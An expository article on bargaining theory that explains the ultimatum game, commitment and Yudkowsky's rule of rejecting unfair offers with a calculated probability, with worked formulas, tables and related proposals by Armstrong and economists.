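# Bargaining policies that accept fair offers and reject unfair ones with a calculated probability

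## The problem of dividing a gain between two parties

A bargaining policy is a rule, fixed before any offer arrives, that determines which offers an agent will accept. Two obvious rules are to accept any offer and to reject any offer below half, and both have serious faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong last edited in 2016, describes a third rule, which is to accept any offer that gives the agent at least its fair share and to reject a smaller offer just often enough that the other side would have done better by making a fair one. The argument for this rule begins with a very simple game.

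### The ultimatum game and the used car

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides $10 for two people to divide. The first person, the demander (experimenters usually write "proposer"), names a division. The second, the responder, can accept it, in which case both take their shares, or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. They play once, with no counteroffers. An offer of $1 to the responder is the same as a demand for $9.

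Outside experiments, many people buy and sell where no market sets the price. In Yudkowsky's example, one person has the only used car for sale in a town and only one other person wants to buy it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off. At $5,001 the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999, and at $7,999 those gains are reversed. Suppose the buyer convinces the seller that he will never pay more than $5,300. She must then choose between $300 of a possible $3,000 gain and nothing, much like a responder who is offered $1 out of $10. The comparison is loose because real car sales involve haggling and reputations. It is closer for a union that can shut down a company, since neither side has a rival offer to turn to.

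The $3,000 is the *surplus*, the total gain that exists only if the parties agree. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one where the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how. Here, they share an interest in obtaining the surplus and conflict over how to divide it. What each party gets without an agreement is the *disagreement point*. In the ultimatum game, it is zero for both. If the car sale fails, the seller keeps a car worth $5,000 to her and the buyer keeps his money, so each measures any gain against that outcome.

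The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which neither party can gain without the other losing. Every complete division of the $10 lies on it, even one that gives one person $9.99 and the other one cent, so avoiding waste does not determine who should get what. A refusal lies off the frontier because some division would have left both people richer. Wolitzky (2024) calls such outcomes bargaining failures in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* and gives strikes, lawsuits and wars as examples.

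The two valuations can't settle the price by themselves, for a reason Schelling (1956) gave in *An Essay on Bargaining*. At any price between $5,000 and $8,000, at least one party would have accepted something worse rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. One party therefore always has a reason to push the other a little further, so there is, in Schelling's words, "no resting place".

### Why a responder who has seen the offer accepts $1

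Game theorists usually solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, then the one before it. Osborne (2004) goes through the steps in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. The responder decides last, and the analysis assumes that she cares only about her own money. She accepts an offer of $1 because rejecting it would leave her with nothing, and she accepts every other positive offer for the same reason. She is indifferent only when the offer is zero.

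The demander can work this out, so he looks for the smallest offer the responder will accept. In whole dollars that is $1, or $0 if she accepts offers that give her nothing. If money can be divided without limit, the only solution is that he offers nothing and she accepts. If she accepted every positive offer and refused only zero, he could improve on any positive offer by halving it, so he would have no best offer.

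People in experiments often refuse offers like these, but the more immediate problem for the theory is that the game has many other equilibria. A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives that player the most, given what the other does. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other. The concept is appealing because, as Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, only an equilibrium can be a prediction that everybody believes and still has reason to fulfil.

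The responder's strategy must specify a response to every possible offer, including offers the demander never makes. Suppose she accepts $7 and refuses everything else. The demander's best response is to offer $7 and keep $3, since any other offer leaves him with nothing. If he offers $7, she can do no better than accept. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same construction works for $2, $5 or almost any other amount. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show this for two indivisible units of a good. They also find an equilibrium with no deal, in which the demander asks for everything, the responder would refuse any offer, and neither can do better by changing alone.

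Economists reject most of these because they don't consider the responder's threat credible. If the demander offered $3 to the woman who insists on $7, she would rather take it than get nothing. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* is a stricter concept that rules out such threats by requiring each strategy to be best after every possible offer, including offers that are never made. If offers must be in whole dollars, only offers of $0 and $1 are possible in such an equilibrium.

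The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the premise that the responder decides afresh after seeing the offer, and that the demander knows she will.

### Commitment and prediction

Schelling studied what happens when the premise fails. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so she doesn't believe him when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she knows he won't pay more than $16,000, so she can either accept that price or keep the house.

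This is a *commitment*, a binding choice of policy that the other party can verify or predict. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing, and if she can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to call it off, the bet never bound the buyer. A party can also commit through its reputation instead of a contract. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

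An agent may also be predictable without having signed anything. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, studies programs that read each other's source code before they move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. One of the programs cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can betray it while it cooperates, and two copies of it cooperate with each other. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that access to source code would be unusual even between artificial agents, but it is normal to have some information about the other party, and source code access is the extreme case.

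Suppose the demander in the ultimatum game can predict how the responder would answer each possible offer, and he makes the offer that pays him best. He offers $1 if she would accept it, but $5 if she would refuse anything less. Her known policy of refusing low offers therefore earns her an extra $4, and it costs her money only when he makes a low offer anyway and she has to refuse it.

Whether a rational agent can still act on this after being offered $1 depends on which decision theory she follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects. She accepts, because accepting gains her a dollar and refusing cannot raise an offer already made. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news about her situation. She accepts here too, because she has already seen the offer and refusing would be news only of a lost dollar. Logical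 decision theory, of which Yudkowsky is a leading proponent, treats the choice as the output of an algorithm that the demander may have reasoned about before making his offer. In its updateless versions, the agent follows the policy that does best across all the offers she might have received, even after seeing the actual one, so she can refuse $1.

She refuses an unfair offer only when her policy could have influenced the offer. If the rules forbid the demander to offer more than $2, she accepts the $2. She also accepts a field's harvest when it yields less than a fair amount of grain.

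A defender of the causal theory can reply that an agent who wanted to bind herself should have done so earlier, and that refusing now just loses her a dollar. Opponents answer that agents who think this way are the ones who get offered $1. Both points seem correct, and how much the second matters depends on how well demanders can predict an agent's response. Yudkowsky concedes that strangers in a laboratory do not know one another's algorithms.

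### When both sides can commit

Commitment works just as well for a greedy responder as for a fair one. Suppose the demander predicts the responder's policy and chooses the offer that leaves him the most money. An updateless responder would then do even better by refusing everything below $9, because the demander would offer $9 and keep $1.

A demander who reasons as she does won't accept this, because if he gives in to responders who insist on $9, responders will insist on $9. Each of them wants to have fixed a policy before the other did, but it is hard to say what "before" means when both are reasoning about each other in the abstract. Yudkowsky calls the result precommitment warfare, and when he wrote about it he knew of no formal solution that anyone had derived from first principles. Schelling had earlier described the same problem between ordinary people. A buyer and a seller each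 mail a letter naming a final, binding price, $16,000 from the buyer and $19,000 from the seller, and the letters cross. The sale fails, although both would have preferred any price in between to no sale.

Muthoo looks at less binding commitments, which a party can revoke at some loss to itself. His example is two governments that stir up public opinion before negotiating over territory. The government that would lose less by backing down is more likely to do so, and if both would lose enough by backing down, they probably reach no settlement.

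Two standard games model this conflict in a simple form. In the Game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst result for both. A driver who visibly cannot swerve wins, unless the other driver has also made himself unable to swerve.

In the Nash demand game, both sides simultaneously claim a share of the surplus. Each side gets its claim if the two claims add up to no more than the total; otherwise, both get nothing. Any two claims that add up to exactly the total form a Nash equilibrium, because a side that claimed more would get nothing and a side that claimed less would get less.

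### Two simple policies

A responder whose policy demanders will predict could accept every offer. This never wastes any of the surplus, but it is *exploitable*, meaning that a demander gains by asking for more than the fair share. In this case, he gains by asking for nearly all of the surplus and offering her $1. Similarly, a car buyer who meets such a seller offers $5,001 and refuses to go higher.

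Refusing everything below $5 solves this problem completely, provided that the demander either agrees that $5 is fair or will offer whatever it takes to get a deal. But if he sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair and offers that, she refuses, and they lose the whole $10 over a cent. The equivalent difference in the car sale is $3. If the seller holds out for $6,500 and the buyer sincerely thinks $6,497 is fair, they lose the entire $3,000 gain.

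If he foresees that she will refuse $4.99, he should add the cent this once. But a demander who always gives responders what they insist on has the same weakness as a responder who accepts everything, and the next responder will insist on $9. So his reason to stay at $4.99 is as good as her reason to stay at $5.

Moving the cut-off doesn't help much either. A responder might decide to refuse only offers below $4, to leave room for honest disagreement about what is fair. But a demander who predicts this will offer her $4 whatever he thinks is fair, and a sincere offer of $3.99 still leaves both of them with nothing. Any fixed cut-off has these two problems. Yudkowsky proposes that she instead refuse offers below $5 with a probability that rises as the offer falls, so that she nearly always accepts $4.99 but nobody can expect to profit by offering less than $5.

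## How the probability of rejection is calculated

The responder sets the probability so that an unfair demand earns the demander less on average than a fair one. Suppose he demands $6 of the $10, leaving her $4, and she thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts with probability p, he gets 6p dollars on average, whereas a fair demand would have brought him $5 for certain. He therefore loses by demanding $6 whenever 6p is less than 5, so she can accept the demand just under five times in six, or about 83% of the time, without making it profitable.

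### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any demand. Let d be what the demander gets if the responder accepts, r what he gets if she refuses, and f what he would get under the deal she considers fair. If she accepts with probability p, he expects pd + (1 − p)r. She wants this to be less than f:

pd + (1 − p)r < f

Subtracting r from both sides and dividing by d − r gives the limit on her acceptance probability:

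p < (f − r)/(d − r)

If the proposer asks for his fair share or less, the responder always accepts. If he asks for more, she has to accept with a probability below (f − r)/(d − r), where f is his fair share, d is what he demands and r is what he gets without a deal. For example, if the demand would give him twice what he would gain from a fair deal, she has to accept it less than half the time. In the ultimatum game r is zero, so the limit is f/d. This policy is called the *acceptance rule*.

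The formula uses only the demander's payoffs. The responder uses her own payoffs to decide what is fair and to identify deals that would leave her worse off than no deal, which she always refuses. For example, a seller whose car is worth $5,000 to her has no reason to accept $4,900, even some of the time.

For $10 and a fair share of $5, the limits are as follows.

| Demand | Left for the responder | Limit on acceptance | Demander expects at the limit | Responder expects at the limit |
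|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The responder does worse than the demander in every row after the first. Yudkowsky accepts this because the rule is meant to stop the demander from profiting from an unfair demand, which does not require equal payoffs.

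Harsher rules would also deter the demander. For example, the responder could accept every offer of half or more and accept smaller offers with a probability equal to the share offered, so she would accept $4 only 40% of the time. The demander would expect $2.40, but her expected payoff would fall from $3.33 to $1.60. Her expected payoff is the offer multiplied by p, so she does best with the highest p that still makes the demand unprofitable. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a LessWrong post about the same game, derived the same limit and drew the same conclusion. Staying just under the limit gives sensible demanders a reason to offer half and gets the responder as much as possible from those who don't.

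The commenter also pointed out that such a rule is equivalent to drawing a cut-off at random before the offer arrives. At the limits in the table, the responder would draw a cut-off of zero half the time and accept anything. Her cut-off would fall between $4 and $5 one time in six, and between zero and $4 the remaining third of the time. On any one occasion she behaves like a responder with a fixed cut-off, but the demander doesn't know which cut-off she has drawn, so he can't offer her exactly that amount.

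### The margin

If the responder accepts exactly at the limit, the demander expects $5 whether he asks for $5, $6 or the whole $10. He has no reason to prefer the fair demand, although she gets $5 from it and nothing if he asks for everything. She therefore has to accept unfair demands slightly less often than the limit allows. This small extra chance of refusal, called the *margin*, makes an unfair demand strictly worse for him than a fair one.

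Yudkowsky adds the margin by raising the fraction to a power slightly above one. If the offer is q dollars, the responder accepts with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. For an offer of $4, this is about 83%, and he gives the expected payoffs as $4.98 for the demander and $3.32 for the responder. These payoffs use the rounded probability. Without rounding it, they are $4.99 and $3.33, so the demander loses just under one cent by asking for the extra dollar.

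A simpler method is to subtract a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, from every limit. The two methods give the demander these expected payoffs:

| Demand | One percentage point below the limit | Limit raised to the power 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | $4.95 | $4.9999 |
| $6 | $4.94 | $4.991 |
| $7 | $4.93 | $4.983 |
| $8 | $4.92 | $4.977 |
| $9 | $4.91 | $4.971 |

With the fixed margin, the demander's expected payoff drops by five cents as soon as he asks for one cent too much. The responder also loses about five cents. These are large losses if the demander sincerely thought $5.01 was fair. Yudkowsky's version avoids the sudden drop. The responder refuses a demand for $5.01 about one time in 500, and the demander loses only a hundredth of a cent on average.

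A penalty this small works only if the demander predicts her very accurately. If he overestimates her chance of accepting a $6 demand by one percentage point, he overvalues the demand by six cents, which outweighs a one-cent penalty. She can use a larger exponent, such as 1.1, which would raise the penalty at $6 to about nine cents. How large the exponent should be also depends on how many other responders accept unfair offers more readily than she does.

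She should also make the margin grow with the demand. If she set her probabilities so that every unfair demand was worth $4.99 to the demander, he would prefer demanding $5 to any of them but have no reason to prefer demanding $6 to demanding $9. A demander who was going to ask for too much anyway might then ask for $9, and she would lose most of the $3.33 she expects from a demand for $6.

### Why the aim is not retaliation

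In *planecrash*, Yudkowsky's online serial novel, older children teach the rule to younger ones who are dividing twelve jellychips. A fair division is six each. If one child proposes to keep seven and give the other five, the second child should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, or about 86%, so that the first child gets slightly less than six chips on average. If the first child wants eight, the probability should be below 6/8, or 75%, by a slightly larger margin, so that asking for eight is worse than asking for seven.

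The teachers insist that the second child's refusals aren't a punishment, even though they become more frequent as the demand grows. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong essay that restates the lesson using $10, includes their explanation that an unfair proposal could be an honest mistake, especially in a situation more complicated than the ultimatum game. The responder therefore shouldn't try to destroy everything the other side hoped to gain. She only has to make sure that neither side can profit by distorting its own estimate of what is fair. A larger demand requires more refusals because there is more profit to cancel.

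A responder who wanted to retaliate against a $6 demand might accept it only two times in three, which would cut the demander's expected payoff to the $4 he offered her. Her own expected payoff would fall from $3.33 to $2.67. A demander who can predict her already loses by asking for $6 under the gentler rule, where she accepts about five times in six, so the harsher rule doesn't change what he should do. A demander who sincerely believes that $6 is fair will ask for it under either rule, and both of them lose more under the harsher one. In the story, a child whose proposal is rejected on a die roll knows that nobody is angry.

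### When the responder insists on too much

The arithmetic does not require the fair share to be $5. A responder could decide that the demander deserves only $1 and accept any larger demand of $d with a probability just under 1/d. If he took her policy as given and maximised his expected money, he would demand $1 and leave her $9. The commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* who derived the limit warned that the method can support almost any division. The responder therefore needs some other basis for deciding what is fair, and the demander needs some protection in case her idea of fairness is greedy.

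Yudkowsky gives the demander a mirror image of the same rule. Suppose the responder refuses everything below $9 and the demander thinks $5 each is fair. If he always offers $9, she gets $4 more than he thinks is fair, but if he never does, both get nothing. He can offer $9 with probability q and otherwise make an offer that she will refuse. She then expects 9q dollars, which is less than $5 as long as q is below 5/9, or about 55.6%. Yudkowsky rounds this down to 55%. At that rate she expects $4.95, slightly less than the $5 she would get from a fair division, and he expects 55 cents instead of nothing.

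If he isn't sure that she is as stubborn as she seems, his offer the rest of the time matters, because she might accept it. Yudkowsky's other suggestion is to offer $9 half the time and $1 half the time. Her expected payoff is then $4.50 if she refuses the $1 and $5 if she accepts it. If he offered $9 with 55% probability, his other offer could be at most about 11 cents without raising her expected payoff above $5.

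A responder with a greedy acceptance curve is easier to deal with than one with a fixed cut-off of $9. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* proposed that the demander choose his best option among those that give the responder an expected payoff below $5. Suppose she accepts demands above $1 with a probability just under 1/d. He can demand $2, which she accepts a little under half the time. Her expected payoff is then about $4 and his is almost $1, so refusing to reward her greed costs him only the small shortfall from $1.

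Yudkowsky would apply the 55% limit even to a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9, provided the demander believes somebody designed it that way. If he made an exception for simple programs, an agent that expected to meet him could rewrite itself as one and collect $9. The exception is safe only when nobody is behind the program. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a bot that nobody controls and that always offers 5%. A responder should accept that offer, as she would accept a poor harvest. In practice, it is hard to tell whether anyone is behind the bot.

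### Outside options and repeated demands

In the ultimatum game, a demander whose offer is rejected gets nothing. Most real demanders have an alternative, and a responder who ignores that alternative will accept unfair offers too often.

In the used car example, the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. If the buyer could instead buy a car in the next town that would leave him $600 better off, the surplus from their deal falls from $3,000 to $2,400. An equal split gives him half of that surplus on top of the $600, for a total gain of $1,800 at a price of $6,200. Suppose he demands a price of $5,300, which would give him $2,700. If the seller used f/d, she would accept up to two times in three. Because he still gets $600 when she refuses, he would expect $2,000, which is more than his fair $1,800. The full formula limits her acceptance rate to (1,800 − 600)/(2,700 − 600),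 or about 57%, and at that limit he expects exactly $1,800.

When a refusal leaves the demander worse off than before, r is negative and the responder can accept more often. This is usually the case in the game of Chicken.

The limit also assumes that the demander can't simply ask again. Suppose he can repeat his $6 demand at no cost, and each time the responder makes a fresh draw and accepts with probability 5/6. Over three attempts, the chance that she refuses every time is only 1 in 216, so he expects $5.97. To prevent this, she has to keep the chance that she accepts at least once at or below f/d. If he has n attempts in total, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which means that

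p ≤ 1 − (1 − f/d)^(1/n)

For a $6 demand, the limit is about 45% per attempt with three attempts and about 16% with ten. As before, she should stay slightly below these limits.

Even a 45% chance of acceptance is too high if he can change his demand between attempts. He can ask for $6 twice and, if she refuses both times, ask for $5, which she always accepts. He gets $6 about 70% of the time and $5 otherwise, for an average of about $5.70. In the general formula, what he gets after a refusal, r, now equals the fair share, f, so f − r is zero and so is the limit. If he can always come back for a fair deal without losing anything, she has to reject every unfair demand before his last attempt.

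It doesn't help her much to draw one cut-off and keep it throughout the negotiation, because he can start by demanding $10 and come down a dollar at a time until she agrees. With the cut-offs described earlier, he would get about $8.23 on average.

The responder has to make her refusal final or make it costly for the proposer to try again. If returning with a fair offer cost him $1, he would get $4 after a refusal instead of $5. She could then accept his $6 demand with a probability of up to (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or half the time, without making it more profitable than a fair offer. Refusal is final in an experiment that allows only one offer, but a car buyer can return with another offer the next morning.

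### What both parties have to know

The responder needs to know the size of the surplus to estimate her fair share, and the acceptance rule does not protect her if the proposer convinces her that the surplus is smaller than it is. If the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer but he convinces the seller that it is worth only $7,000 to him, she will think the surplus is $2,000 and that $6,000 is a fair price. He offers $6,000, she accepts with certainty, and he gains $2,000 instead of $1,500.

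She also needs to know how much the demander values each outcome, which the amounts of money may not reflect. A demander who needs $6 tonight to repay a dangerous creditor would much rather have an 83% chance of $6 than $5 for certain, so the limits in the table wouldn't deter him. The units don't matter, since multiplying f, d and r by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the limit unchanged. If she knows only that a deal would give him between $6 and $9, she has to use the limit for $9 to be safe.

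Finally, the demander has to believe that the responder will really decide by a random draw. Once she has a $4 offer, she could skip the draw and take the money. If she accepts, he can't tell whether she made the draw.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an example from its writer's own job. Before a year-end performance review, the writer told their boss how likely they were to stay at the company after each possible result: 100% after the highest available rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a six on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss didn't see the roll. The writer had offered to commit to a random number in advance by publishing a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that the number hasn't been changed, but the boss didn't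 think that was necessary.

The writer didn't calculate these percentages from the employer's payoffs, and nobody can tell whether the schedule influenced the rating. The writer ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, where people are used to thinking in probabilities. One commenter expected that in most other workplaces an employee who did this would get a reputation for playing nasty games and permanently lose colleagues' trust.

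Another commenter objected that random refusal gets no better offer from a rational demander than a firm promise to refuse anything below half, and that it gives overoptimistic demanders a reason to risk asking for more. The first point is correct, because $5 is the best demand under both policies. Random refusal does better only when someone demands more than $5 anyway, because the responder then usually gets something. The second point is a real drawback, and it is largest when many demanders are overconfident and few sincerely disagree about what is fair.

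### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky first suggested the rule in private discussion, then wrote about it in an Arbital article that later moved to LessWrong. He was replying to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always stay on the Pareto frontier and also give other agents no reason to lie about their utility functions, the numbers that represent how much they value each outcome. Yudkowsky gave up always staying on the frontier in order to keep a property similar to the second, that agents have no reason to lie about what they think is fair. He still wanted to stay as close to the frontier as possible.

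In 2013 Yudkowsky published an earlier version in which agents settled for worse and worse bargains without random refusals. One reader replied with a version that used random acceptance but had no margin, so a demander would have been indifferent between fair and unfair demands. When Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital article, he didn't know whether economists had already proposed something similar, but he said he wouldn't be surprised if they had.

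The jellychip lesson in *planecrash* came later. In 2024, Mikhail Samin presented the calculation in a post and a paper as a procedure for games in general, including those where the unfair demand comes with a threat.

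## What happens when both parties have their own fair point

A demander who sincerely believes that $6 of the $10 is his fair share will think a responder who insists on $5 is greedy. He can use the acceptance rule against her just as she uses it against him, and neither has a reason to give way. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in 2013 in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post about an idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed that two such agents can still make a deal, as long as each agent gets less than the other thinks it deserves.

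### Four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, play four rounds and can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements without an outside enforcer. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

If Alice and Bob betray each other in every round, they score (8, 8), with Alice's points first. This is a Nash equilibrium and serves as the disagreement point. If they always cooperate, they score (12, 12), which is on the Pareto frontier. The outcome (9, 14) is also on the frontier, and they reach it if Alice cooperates in all four rounds and Bob betrays her in one.

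Suppose Bob's code shows that he will agree only to (9, 14). Alice would get 9 by accepting and 8 by refusing. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, as a responder should refuse $1, because otherwise every agent that could read her code would offer her (9, 14) and never (12, 12).

His definition of an unexploitable agent assumes that some "magical" method has already picked the fair outcome. Equal numbers don't make an outcome fair, because Alice's points and Bob's have no common unit. An unexploitable agent does worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, it does worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. If (12, 12) is the fair outcome, Alice can't accept (9, 14), because she would lose three points while Bob gained two.

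The definition allows many deals between (12, 12) and (8, 8). Suppose Bob honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) favors Alice. (These numbers are only illustrative, since Bob can get at most 12⅔ in this game if Alice gets 11.) If Alice accepts (11, 13), Bob gains an extra point because of his fairness standard, and other agents have a reason to adopt a similar one.

Suppose they settle on expected payoffs of (10, 11). Bob gets one point less than if he had agreed with Alice that (12, 12) was fair, so nobody who watches him has a reason to copy his standard. Alice gets one point less than the 11 that Bob thinks she deserves, so he hasn't rewarded her for what he sees as greed. Both consider the deal unfair, but each does better than at (8, 8).

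### Stepping down from the fair point

To find such a deal, each agent prepares a list of outcomes it would accept. In Yudkowsky's example, the list begins with the agent's own fair point, (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step lowers the agent's payoff by two and its opponent's by one. The agent accepts the larger loss because the step's only purpose is to make sure that the opponent loses something.

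Suppose this is Alice's list. Bob thinks (97, 103) is fair, and he gives up two points for each point that Alice loses.

| Steps down | Alice's list | Bob's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 100) | (97, 103) |
| 1 | (98, 99) | (96, 101) |
| 2 | (96, 98) | (95, 99) |
| 3 | (94, 97) | (94, 97) |

The lists meet at (94, 97). Alice and Bob each get three points less than the other thinks they deserve.

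If Alice had been greedier and started from (103, 97), the lists would have met at (91, 91), which is worse for her. But she would have done better by accepting Bob's standard from the start, because they would have agreed on (97, 103) immediately and she would have got 97 instead of 94. Yudkowsky argues that she still shouldn't give in, because Bob isn't the only agent she might meet, and others would exploit a looser standard. For the same reason, she shouldn't adjust her list to suit each opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims.

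He also suggests ending the list well short of the disagreement point if the deals on it become too lopsided. The agent accepts no deal past the end of the list. Two agents whose standards differ only moderately should reach a deal before that point, but an agent with an extremely skewed standard will usually get nothing from the negotiation.

Alice also has to account for what Bob can get elsewhere. Suppose he thinks her price for paperclips is too high, and she offers him half as many at a lower price so that he gains less from the sale. If a shop next door makes him the same offer, he can buy the other half there. He then has all the paperclips he wanted at the lower price, so he has gained by insisting on it.

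### Destroying value or drawing lots

Stepping down requires outcomes between a full deal and no deal. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob can cooperate in fewer rounds, and two people dividing $10 could throw some of it away. A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, so she has to choose between them by lottery.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked out such a lottery for Bob's proposal of (11, 13). If Alice accepts it 80% of the time and they otherwise get (8, 8), Bob expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, which Alice considers his fair share. Alice expects 10.4. The general formula for the acceptance rule gives the same 80% limit, (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), before she subtracts a margin.

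The lottery hurts Alice more than necessary, because each refusal takes away her gain as well as Bob's. The same thing happens when a responder refuses a $6 demand one time in six, which leaves the demander expecting $5 and her only $3.33. If they could instead throw away one of the demander's dollars, he would still get $5 and she would keep her $4.

A lottery can do equally well if they also change the division. Suppose they agree that with 90% probability he gets about $5.56 and she gets about $4.44, and that otherwise both get nothing. Their expected payoffs are then $5 and $4. But they would have to negotiate this before the draw, which the ultimatum game doesn't allow.

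### Armstrong's alternative

In reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule that gives each party what the other thinks it deserves. Alice thinks (100, 100) is fair and Bob thinks (97, 103) is fair, so Alice gets 97 and Bob gets 100. Each gets three points more than at (94, 97), where their lists met, so Armstrong's outcome Pareto-dominates the earlier one. He argued that no outcome could improve on it as long as neither party may get more than the other considers fair.

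Under this rule, Bob's fairness standard affects only Alice's payoff, so he can't gain by exaggerating what he deserves. Unfortunately, he can't lose by it either. In the $10 example, if the responder thinks $5 each is fair, the demander gets $5 whatever he claims. The responder gets whatever he says she deserves, whether that is $4 or nothing.

A commenter used the name "pirates" for agents that maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other party. A pirate would say that the responder deserves nothing. Pirates are rational in the usual game-theoretic sense, which doesn't specify how an agent chooses between outcomes it values equally. Perhaps few real agents are pirates, but the commenter argued that when a choice doesn't affect an agent's own payoff, a little spite or noise is enough to decide it. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness gives a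 pirate a reason to be fair. If an agent would give up a small amount of its own payoff to hurt others, the penalty must be larger than that amount.

Yudkowsky worried instead about populations in which a few agents are easy to exploit. Suppose nearly all responders think they deserve $5 but a few will settle for $4. Under Armstrong's rule, a demander who claims $6 still gets $5 from most of them and $6 from the few. Even one such responder makes the larger claim worthwhile. But if everyone comes to claim $6, each party gets only the $4 left by the other's claim, and they waste $2 of every $10.

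### How large the penalty should be

Armstrong's rule is what remains of Yudkowsky's procedure when the penalty falls to zero. Let s be the number of points that Alice takes from Bob for each point she falls below her own fair share, so that s is 1/2 in her list above. Suppose Bob uses the same s. By symmetry, each of them ends up some number of points, x, below what the other thinks they deserve. Alice thinks she deserves 100 and Bob thinks she deserves 97, so she is 3 + x points below her own fair share, and she makes Bob lose s(3 + x). This loss has to equal x, which gives

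x = 3s/(1 − s)

| s | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94 | 97 |
| 1/10 | 96.67 | 99.67 |
| 1/100 | 96.97 | 99.97 |
| 0 | 97 | 100 |

If s is 1, the two lists run parallel and never meet, so they get no deal.

Alice gains from a smaller penalty even if Bob doesn't change his. If she lowers hers to zero and he keeps his at 1/2, she gets 95.5 instead of 94, because they now agree after fewer steps down his list. Commenters on the post concluded that both agents should make their penalties as small as possible. One of them argued that if sufficiently intelligent agents could inspect each other's decision algorithms perfectly, their penalties would approach zero and the outcome would approach Armstrong's. Agents that trust each other less would need larger penalties.

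This argument treats the two fair points as fixed, but a smaller penalty also makes it cheaper to exaggerate one's fair point. Suppose a demander claims $6 from a responder who thinks $5 each is fair, and both use s = 1/10. He gets about $4.89 on average, so he loses 11 cents by making the claim. If one responder in ten would let him have $6, he gains a dollar from that one and loses 11 cents on each of the other nine, so he breaks even. When both sides use the same s, exaggerating pays if more than a fraction s of responders give in. A penalty of 1/100 therefore deters exaggeration only if fewer than one responder in a hundred gives in.

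The commenter who worked out the 80% lottery suggested another way to avoid the waste, which is to give a third agent whatever the first two can't agree on. If the demander gets $5 and the responder gets $4, the third agent gets the remaining dollar. The danger is bribery, since the demander could exaggerate his claim at no cost to himself and secretly share the third agent's winnings. The commenter suggested lowering the payoffs enough to cancel the profit from a bribe, or involving so many agents that bribery becomes impractical. Neither fix helps when a deal requires everyone to take part, because no outsider is left to receive the surplus.

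### Similar mechanisms in economics

Yudkowsky asked his readers whether the idea was already in the literature. Economists had studied a closely related idea called meta-bargaining. Each of two players chooses a bargaining solution, which is a formula that picks one division in any bargaining problem, and a mechanism determines the outcome when their formulas pick different divisions.

In van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each player demands what its own formula gives it. The mechanism then removes every outcome that gives a player more than it demanded, and the players apply their formulas again to what is left. Like stepping down, this can waste part of the surplus. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the mechanism is not Pareto optimal and proposed a modified version.

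Unlike Armstrong's rule, Van Damme's mechanism also gives the players a reason to agree on a standard. If they may choose only formulas that meet certain conditions, such as treating both players symmetrically and ignoring the units of their payoffs, then the only formula that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains. But the result depends on the mechanism. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a different mechanism, by Chun, so that the only such equilibrium is the egalitarian solution, which gives both players equal gains. Two players who disagree about fairness could therefore also disagree about which mechanism to use.

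### Fair sets

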